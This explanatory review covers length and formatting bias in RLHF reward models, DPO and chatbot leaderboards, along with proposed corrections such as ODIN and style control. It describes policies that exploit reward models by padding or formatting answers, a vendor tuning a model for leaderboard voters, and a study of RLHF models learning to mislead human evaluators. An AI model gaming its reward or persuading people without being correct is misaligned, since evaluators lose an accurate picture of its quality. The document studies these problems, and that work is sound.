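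Changes to PPO itself did no better. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled rewards, and excluding overlong answers from training. Some combinations failed to train. The rest usually produced shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but the answers were always longer than before PPO training, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's only 41% to 49% of the time.

Not every reward makes answers longer. The same researchers trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless. Some recent reward models also penalise length when judging ordinary answers.

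### A second reward model to absorb the bias

Since the reward model was the main source of the problem, several groups tried to change how it learns. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a method called a product of experts, training two reward models together and then discarding one.

The main model has 7 billion parameters and reads the text normally. The small model has 560 million, and random noise blurs the meaning of the words it reads without changing how many there are. Training combines the two models' outputs into one prediction of which answer people preferred. When people preferred the longer answer and the small model already predicts this, little error remains for the main model to learn from, so it learns more from pairs that length doesn't explain. PPO then uses only the main model.

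On a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, ordinary PPO made one policy's answers 34% longer than at the start, while the new method made them 14% longer. Counting ties as half a win, human judges gave the policy trained with the new method a win rate of 57% against ordinary PPO and 54% against the starting model.

The reward model changed less. Across three base models, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not eliminate the bias. The method also doesn't train the small model to learn length specifically, so the small model can absorb any simple pattern, including one that people have good reason to like, which makes the main model less likely to learn it.

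### One score for length and another for quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the separation explicit. Their reward model has two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training uses the sum of the two to predict which answer people preferred, and adds a second quantity to minimise:

$$\left|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\right| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The quantity is smallest when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. Another term pushes the two outputs to draw on different directions in the model's internal representation. After training, the researchers discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

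The study used 22,065 human comparisons, and people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The quality score had almost no correlation with length (−0.03), yet accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, so most preferences could be predicted without relying on length.

The quality score was much less accurate when people had preferred the shorter answer. It matched their choice 45.4% of the time, which is better than the ordinary reward model's 39.3% but worse than chance. When people had preferred the longer answer, the quality score matched their choice 82.4% of the time.

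The correlation can be near zero despite this gap because it covers answers to many different prompts, while the accuracy test compares two answers to the same prompt. The quality score could still be higher for the longer of those two answers. Alternatively, the longer answers may usually have been better, which would make the pairs where the shorter one won unusually hard to predict.

Chen and colleagues compared the policies at equal average lengths so that a judge's preference for longer answers could not decide the result. GPT-4 judged policies trained with the quality score better than those trained with an ordinary reward model at every length from 210 tokens up. Eight students, who rated answers to 60 prompts per comparison, reached the same verdict at all three lengths tested. A plain length penalty also helped, but less.

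### Length without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to repair. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two public datasets. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarisation data. Although the preferred answers were only 5% and 8% longer, the trained models gave answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

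Their correction starts from the usual training objective and subtracts α points per token from the reward. Carrying that term through the derivation of DPO gives the following loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, where σ is the logistic function:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\right)$$

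Only the last term is new, and it changes how much each pair affects training. Suppose α is 0.01, one of the values used for dialogue, and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The last term is then +1, so at the start of training the formula already gives the preferred answer a 73% probability of winning, and the pair has about half its usual influence. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the term is −1 and the pair has about one and a half times its usual influence.

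With this correction, answers stayed much closer to their original length, and GPT-4 judged their quality to be about the same as with ordinary DPO at the same β. Corrected models could also be optimised more strongly, with a small β, without giving longer answers than an ordinary model with β = 0.5. Their win rates were close to 20% higher than that model's on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

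Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of dialogue answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, though further training kept making the answers longer. The corrected model improved steadily for two full passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO exploits length first and then fails to learn subtler features.

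Park and colleagues also looked for length bias in DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. On answers from the training data, the reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained model wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance. They interpret this as a bias that appears only outside the training data.

Some of that correlation would appear even if training never favoured length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and on a model's own answers each token adds a positive amount on average, because the model tends to choose tokens that training has made more probable. Longer answers therefore have more implicit reward, which may be why the corrected models showed the correlation too.

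*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a later correction that changes how the loss counts the probability of long answers. The paper reports that answers became 10% to 40% shorter and performance improved.

### Teaching with rewritten answers

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) address length bias through the training data. Discarding pairs can balance length, but it can't show what score the same content would have received in fewer words. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers in two ways. Some rewrites keep the meaning but add or remove filler to change the length. Others keep the length but make the content worse, for example by removing details.

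One study used a reference model to score 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, then scored them again using rewrites that changed only length. In 47% of the pairs, the model's choice reversed in more than half of the comparisons that used rewrites. This rate is high, but it can't be generalized to all preference data because the pairs were selected for having a longer preferred answer.

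Suppose the model chose a long answer A over a short answer B, but chose B once GPT-4o-mini had cut A to B's length. Kim and colleagues add a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. They also add pairs in which A beats a version of itself with the same length but worse content. The labels in the first kind of pair come from the model's reversed choice, not from a person. If GPT-4o-mini removed something useful while shortening A, the model may have switched to B because of that loss.

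After retraining, the reward model's scores depended much less on length. When people preferred a clearly shorter answer, the original model agreed with them 25% of the time and the retrained model 49%. But guessing would achieve about 49%, and the retrained model averaged 51% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Kim and colleagues reduced the length bias but did not show that the reward model could recognise quality well.

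The trained policies are better evidence for the method. With the retrained reward model, PPO produced answers about half as long as with the original, and the policy's win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28% to 33%. When adjusted for length, as some leaderboards do, the win rate rose from 19% to 37%. Shorter answers alone don't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with a reimplementation of ODIN wrote answers of similar length and won only 11% of comparisons, or 12% after adjustment. ODIN may transfer poorly to other models, or the reimplementation may have been at fault.

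### When a longer answer is a better one

Longer answers can say more, although all these corrections treat length as a distraction. One WebGPT prompt is a question about which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. Before PPO, the policy answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained why the other options fail. This is a single example, and training may have changed the length and the choice independently, but it shows why counting extra tokens isn't enough to tell whether an answer got worse.

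Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide an answer's quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. They estimate information mass with a measure of entropy, which rises as answers get longer.

GPT-4, acting as judge, evidently rewarded more than word count. It preferred an original answer to the same answer repeated three times, which added no information, and it rejected long answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Answers to requests for more detail beat GPT-4's ordinary answers 66% of the time, while answers to requests for concision won 16%.

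Human raters gave similar results, with win rates of 62% for detailed answers and 11% for concise ones, so people share the machine judges' preference for fuller answers. Hu and colleagues then repeated the comparison using opponents of similar length. Detailed answers won 56% of the time and concise ones 30%, so about half of the detailed answers' advantage disappeared.

They applied the same length matching to DPO, using the open TÜLU 2 models. Training lengthened the answers by about 40%, and at every model size the win rate rose less against opposing answers of similar length than against the standard ones. But most of the gain remained, at 3.2 points instead of 4.7 for the smallest model and 7.0 instead of 8.3 for the largest.

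This is very different from the 2% that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, partly because one study measures a reward model's score and the other a judge's preferences. The models and training data also differ. In both studies, length contributes to the apparent improvement, though the amount varies widely.

More information does not always make an answer more useful. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt that asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words over a shorter one, but people chose the shorter one. The question was simple, so they did not want the extra length or information.

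They also report that ten widely used reward models scored detailed answers higher than concise ones, which they call length bias. By their own argument, some of that difference may be fair credit for the extra information. Removing all influence of length from a score can remove this credit too. This may partly explain why, when people preferred the longer answer, ODIN's quality score matched their choice less often than an ordinary reward model's score did (82.4% against 86.8%).

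## Bold text and lists in votes, reward models and trained models

Bold text and lists are almost as easy to count as words, and a researcher can remove them from an answer without changing its wording. The effect of length is harder to isolate because shortening an answer nearly always removes some of its content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used these properties of formatting to trace it from preference data to reward models, and then to the policies trained against them.

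### Pairs that differ only in formatting

They started with seven open models' answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two anonymous answers. They then removed a given pattern, such as bold text, from answers that contained it and kept the rest, producing 200 counterfactual pairs for each pattern. GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models judged the pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

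| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

Four of the six open models chose the bold version more than 95% of the time. Zephyr usually chose the plain one, and FsfairX strongly favoured answers without emojis, so these biases are common but differ in direction. The list column may be inaccurate, because a more detailed breakdown in the same paper implies different figures, 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.

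OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained on data designed to remove several other biases. After retraining, the model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Like the correlations between score and length, these percentages measure how consistently a judge favors one kind of answer, not how strongly. GPT-4 Turbo could declare a tie and did for 19% of the bold pairs. A reward model that outputs decimal scores almost never ties, so when two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold text determines which one wins.

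The edited answers may also be slightly worse than the originals. Removing the formatting from a bold heading leaves a stray line of ordinary text, and deleting a link can delete information. Some of the preference for the originals could therefore be a reasonable response to these flaws.

### People and GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues counted patterns in existing preference data to compare people's preferences with GPT-4's. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, against 4.5% of the rejected ones. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the rejected ones. People also tended to choose longer answers and answers with exclamation marks.

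The gaps were wider when GPT-4 was the judge. The data came from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from a GPT-4 model. Bold text appeared in 42.8% of the preferred answers and 16.8% of the rejected ones. But the same GPT-4 model wrote one of the two answers in every comparison. If that model uses a lot of bold and usually wins because its answers are better, the gap would appear even with a judge that ignored formatting.

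Zhang and colleagues conclude that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. In the Arena votes, emojis appeared in 0.73% of preferred answers and 0.62% of rejected ones, and links in 1.20% and 1.08%, respectively. These differences are in the same direction as GPT-4's, but they are so small that chance could account for much of them. It is safer to conclude only that the votes show no clear preference.

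In two examples, formatting changed GPT-4's choice between answers with different content. The first prompt was a question about what the last word uttered at the end of the world will be. GPT-4 initially preferred an answer that drew on the Bible and Dostoevsky to one that imagined a few scenarios. When the researchers added bold text and a numbered list to the second answer, GPT-4 chose it instead, although the formatted version was missing a sentence. The other example is a trigonometry problem that both answers solve correctly. Both examples were chosen to illustrate a reversal, so they don't show how often it happens.

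### Five hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues added a formatting bias to training data themselves to test whether it causes one in the reward model, which counting patterns in existing data can't show. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset graded by GPT-4, and removed every pair in which an answer contained the pattern under study. They trained a baseline reward model on the remaining pairs, then trained others on the same data plus a small number of counterfactual pairs, each with the formatted version labelled as the better one.

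| Biased pairs added | Chose bold | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Each row tests bold and lists in separate reward models. If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs, 0.7% is about 500 pairs and 0.14% is about 100, which was enough to move the preference for lists by 20 points.

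So few pairs can have such a large effect because nothing else in the filtered data affects how the reward model scores formatting. The two answers in each added pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model must score the formatting to reduce its error on them. The test pairs were made in the same way as the added pairs, which probably makes the effect look stronger than it would on ordinary answers.

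Zhang and colleagues treat the baseline's 57.5% as evidence that filtering leaves a significant bias towards bold text. With 200 test pairs, an unbiased reward model would usually choose the bold version about 43% to 57% of the time, so 57.5% is a borderline result. A second filtered model, trained for a later experiment in the same paper, chose the bold version 49% of the time.

The model they trained on UltraFeedback with no filtering and no added pairs chose bold 89% of the time and lists 92.5%, so the ordinary data produced at least as much bias as the deliberate attack. GPT-4 had graded qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately in UltraFeedback before averaging them, but this evidently didn't keep formatting out of the score. That undercuts their explanation that this grading accounts for Zephyr's relative lack of bias.

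### From the reward model to the policy

The researchers then used four of these reward models in best-of-n sampling to choose among answers from Llama-3-8B-it, an open chat model that already used bold text in 42.8% of its answers and lists in 57.1%. Both shares rose with the number of candidates under all four reward models. With up to 256 candidates, the reward model with both added biases raised bold text to 51.9% and lists to 64.4%.

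The rise is modest, given that this reward model scored the bold version higher in 83% of the counterfactual pairs. On any prompt where Llama sometimes uses bold, a set of 256 answers will almost certainly include a bolded one, so the share would have risen far more if bold text had outweighed everything else in the reward model's scores. The bonus for bold was consistent but apparently small compared with the effect of other differences between answers.

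DPO also made the model use more bold and more lists with each of the four reward models, including the filtered baseline. For each of 59,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst of five answers from the policy, and DPO trained on those pairs. The baseline's result shows that the policy can change even when the preference data contains no examples of the pattern, and Zhang and colleagues take it as proof that deleting formatted examples doesn't solve the problem. But the baseline had chosen lists in only 51% of the counterfactual pairs, so a direct bonus for lists is an unlikely cause. More likely, Llama's answers with lists tended to be better or fuller in other ways, and the reward model favoured them for that. Hahm and colleagues had found the same effect with unbiased selection.

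For the remaining runs, the researchers switched to a model that hardly used bold. They compared ordinary DPO, which trains once on answers from the starting model, with iterative DPO, which trains in three rounds and collects new answers from the current policy before each round. They also ran PPO. These runs used the reward model with both added biases. The table also includes a public model from an earlier project involving two of the same researchers. That project used the same starting model, but an ordinary reward model and more preference data.

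| Model | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Public model, iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100, while single-pass DPO multiplied them by about 12. After its first round, on 20,000 pairs, the iterative run roughly matched single-pass DPO on 60,000 pairs, so repetition mattered more than the amount of data.

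Part of the reason is probably that the researchers replaced the reference policy at the start of every round. The penalty then applies only to how far the policy moves from its most recent version, so its distance from the original can keep growing. In principle, three rounds at β = 0.1 can change the odds of a feature as much as one round at about 0.033.

The public model ended up using more bold text than any of the others, although nobody had deliberately biased its reward model. The experiment therefore shows that biased rewards can spread formatting, but not how much of the spread came from the added pairs. Measuring that would require an iterative run with the filtered reward model for comparison.

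As formatting spread, scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose with iterative DPO and fell with PPO. Scores on a harder maths test and a programming test changed by no more than a point or two. The one large gain was on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, and adjusting for length doesn't remove a preference for bold text.

### A separate score for formatting

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the reward model with ODIN's two-score design. Their second score tracks the number of bold phrases or list items instead of length, and the extra training term keeps the quality score from correlating with that number.

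Unlike length, which every answer has, bold text appears in few answers in the training data. In a batch with almost none, the correlation is unstable, and correcting for it damages the reward model. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs containing the pattern together and skipped the correction term for batches without any. They compared the result with an ordinary reward model and with a simpler remedy, deleting all pairs that contained bold text or lists. The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench, after removing test pairs in which formatting might have influenced the label.

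| Training | Bold | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores, pairs grouped | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias on the counterfactual pairs, but accuracy dropped in every category. Lists are so common that deletion discarded 57% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset, though they do not compare it with a random sample of the same size. The two-score model removed nearly all of the bias without that loss of accuracy. Grouping was essential for bold text. Without it, accuracy in the four categories fell to between 60.9% and 81.5% at the same strength of correction.

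Ranking existing chat models with the corrected reward model moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up two places to first and Llama-3-70B down three. No policy was trained against it. ODIN's quality score had almost no overall correlation with length, but it still erred more often when the shorter answer was preferred. Near-neutral results on 200 pairs therefore don't guarantee that a policy would stop adding bold text.

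### Taking style out of a public vote

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model one strength in place of an answer's score. If voters like formatting, a model can gain strength by formatting heavily, without giving better answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control, which adds style to the formula as a competitor in its own right:

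$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function and θ is a model's strength. Each $z_s$ measures how the two answers differ in one style feature, and $\gamma_s$ is that feature's weight in predicting the votes. The four features are length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes, and the leaderboard ranks models by θ alone.

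The difference in each feature is relative to the total:

$$z_s = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

For the same 20-token gap, the fraction is 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

In the regression, length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If these weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, then between equally strong models an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes, and an answer with one standard deviation more bold text wins 50.5%. When the regression left out length, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so length accounts for most of the apparent preference for lists.

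These small weights are compatible with GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% for bold text. The two answers in a counterfactual pair differ only in formatting, so even a small preference can decide between them. Answers from different models usually differ in many other ways, and a small preference for formatting rarely determines which one wins.

The ranks still moved. The next table gives places on the overall leaderboard, where several models can share a place.

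| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting affected Claude 3 Opus's standing more than length did, although LMSYS calls all the formatting effects secondary. On a separate leaderboard for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, while Grok-2-mini fell from fifth to thirteenth.

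### What the regression can't separate

The formula gives each model its own strength, so the style weights come from differences between votes on the same two models. Suppose model A tends to beat model B on prompts where A's answer is unusually long. The regression attributes those wins to length, but A's answers may be longer on those prompts because they contain more substance. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning questions, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

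If the weight for length partly reflects substance, style control penalises models too heavily when they write long answers for good reasons. It could also correct too little for length, for instance if models ramble on prompts they can't handle. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Showing some voters an answer with its formatting and others the same answer without it would resolve much of this uncertainty.

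The formula also gives each feature the same weight for all prompts, so a numbered list counts as much in a letter of condolence as in a recipe. It corrects only for the features it includes. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive, after the site's operators noticed that newer models wrote more emotionally. LMArena gives the same warning about these additions, since cheerful answers may also be better.

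AlpacaEval's length control asks a similar question of GPT-4's judgements. It fits a logistic regression with a term for the difference in length, then predicts what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. The length term is

$$\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\text{standard deviation of } \ell_A - \ell_B}\right)$$

where ℓ is length. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out, at 0.76 for a gap of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, so making a very long answer even longer changes the correction little. Bold text and lists have no term at all. In the iterative DPO run, the adjusted win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1% while bold text went from almost nothing to a quarter of answers. Some of that gain could be GPT-4's preference for formatting, and length control can't say how much.

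### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it promoted one of them, Maverick, with a leaderboard result from a different version than the one developers downloaded. The announcement, as the software developer Simon Willison reproduced it, cited an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Tech Edition, a technology news site, reported that this score put it in second place and that Meta's own website described this version as "optimised for conversationality".

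LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests and adding the public version to the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that it was changing the policy. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions and that the leaderboard entry included the word "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions of its models.

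In the published contests, the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

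The episode shows that a developer could tune a model for these voters and do very well. The two versions presumably shared much of their knowledge, so the comparison is closer than most. But they may have differed in more than style, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 2nd to 32nd came from features such as emoticons. Meta did not explain in its statements how it customised the model or whether a reward model was involved.

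*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Chatbot Arena. It argues that companies with closed models had far more access to the site's data, which made it easier to overfit to its voters. A developer that tests several versions privately and publishes the best is using a form of best-of-n sampling, with models in place of answers and voters in place of the reward model. This makes any style the voters favour more common among published models, even if no developer tries to exploit it.

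### Style control in 2026

Arena still uses style control. Arena says on its help page that it chose the Bradley-Terry formula partly because it is easy to add extra features, "which we use for style control". LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party record of the rankings, labelled style control the default view of the text leaderboard in October 2026. A competing leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), similarly corrects for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

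Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 it stopped applying the correction to the leaderboard for models with web search, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. The weights therefore describe how a group of voters judged answers to certain kinds of prompt, rather than human taste in general.

In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of models that had been tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. In May 2026, it added two more terms to the regression for votes taken in the middle of a conversation. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Since June 2026, it has run a separate leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), which also counts behaviour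 such as whether users download the files or ask for another attempt. It is harder to influence this behaviour with bold text, although users will probably still download a file that merely looks good.

### Formatting as something users want

There is a serious case that much of the preference for formatting is reasonable, though all of these corrections treat it as a fault. People read answers to use them, and bold text helps them find the sentence they need. LMSYS acknowledges this when it introduces its correction, writing that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it".

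On this view, the counterfactual pairs are much weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Zhang and colleagues' claim that an unbiased reward model should choose the formatted version about 50% of the time is true only if the formatting is worthless. If formatting helps even slightly, a careful reader comparing two answers with identical words should choose the formatted one every time, so a score of 89.5% might be evidence of good judgement.

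The voters on Arena also have a strong claim to know what they want, since they wrote the prompts and have to read the answers. Subtracting the effect of lists from their votes overrides their preferences. It also ranks the models as if they had no style of their own, and nobody can use them that way. Someone choosing a chat assistant may reasonably care more about the unadjusted ranking. Formatting can deserve reward in training too. A reward model that scores a recipe in numbered steps the same as one dense paragraph with identical content fails to capture a difference that a good editor would notice.

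Zhang and colleagues answer that even a preference people really hold can cause trouble once a policy is trained to satisfy it, because adding formatting is much easier than improving content. This seems right to both methodical critics and defenders of the vote, because the objection is only to how training uses the preference.

A vote for some bold text over none doesn't show how much bold text people want. The test pairs and the added training pairs in this study all compare an answer that has a pattern with a version that has the pattern removed. From such data, a reward model could learn to raise the score slightly for every bold phrase, so an answer with thirty would score higher than one with three. Readers would probably object, since bold text stands out only when the text around it is plain. Only pairs that compare three bold phrases with thirty would train the reward model not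 to keep raising the score.

Vote totals also average over different prompts and people. If answers with bullets win only 55% of comparisons, a policy that uses bullets in nine answers out of ten will often use them where voters would have preferred an answer without them. A reward model that had learned where lists help would not have this effect.

Preferring the bolded version of a correct answer does not mean a reader would accept a wrong answer with better layout, which is the trade-off that tests such as RM-Bench examine. On a leaderboard, formatting earns votes only when an answer has more of it than its rival, so the advantage disappears once every developer has added more, although the extra formatting remains.

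So giving formatting some credit is reasonable. The dispute should be about how much and on which prompts, and there is little evidence on either. After iterative DPO, the share of the policy's answers containing bold text rose from under 0.4% to 26.9%. The share was 7.6% among the answers people preferred in the Arena votes, but the prompts and models were different, so the gap doesn't measure an excess. Some of the increase may have been an improvement. Testing that would require showing readers the newly formatted answers, prompt by prompt, beside plain versions of the same text.

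## Wrong answers that read well

Readers can see when an answer has too much bold text, but they may not notice that it is wrong. If raters choose a wrong answer because it reads well, it enters the preference data as the better answer. A policy trained on such data could become more convincing without becoming more accurate. This is most likely if raters miss more errors in some styles than in others.

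### What raters overlook

For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways. One answer was correct and well written, three contained factual errors, and two had the facts right but imitated a learner's spelling or grammar. Each answer had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The major errors in response to a question about coping with stress included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day.

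The researchers had 377 crowd workers compare the answers in pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 pairs. The models GPT-4 and Claude-1 also judged them. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
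|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

The crowd rated the answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, which corresponds to winning 58% of comparisons between the two. The crowd also rated it ten points above the ungrammatical answer, but that gap is too small to mean much. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. Among the experts, the shortening lowered the rating by 133 points and the errors by 270.

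Some of the crowd's ratings may be close together because the votes were noisy. The crowd agreed with the experts barely more than they would have by chance (0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But noise alone doesn't explain why length mattered more to the crowd than accuracy.

Wu and Aji then asked the judges to rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. With this change, GPT-4 rated the short correct answer well above the longer one with three minor errors, but the crowd still barely distinguished short correct answers (963 points for accuracy) from short answers with major errors (955). A separate accuracy rating helps only if the judge can spot the errors. *Style Over Substance* has had several successors, including *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which tests language models that judge scientific ideas.

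Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They gave language models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain, then had them write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

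| Hidden instruction about tone | Answers where the crowd marked a factual error | Answers where the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' percentages are rough, since 300 answers across five styles leave about 60 for each, but that can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

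The crowd reported similar error rates for two of the other styles, very simple language (5.1%) and very complex language (4.4%). An assertive tone therefore seems to hide errors in a way that complex language does not.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores that other raters gave. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the scores, or good answers may come across as more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. They call this result preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

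A reward model trained on judgements like these can learn that an assertive tone is worth something in itself.

### Approval and correctness after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training exploits such weaknesses. It compared people's judgements of a model's answers before and after PPO, on two tasks with known correct answers.

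The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests. The policies were small open models with 7 billion parameters.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule roughly imitated people in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's correlation with human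 judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two humans.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model wrote an answer before or after training. Each task used 250 questions.

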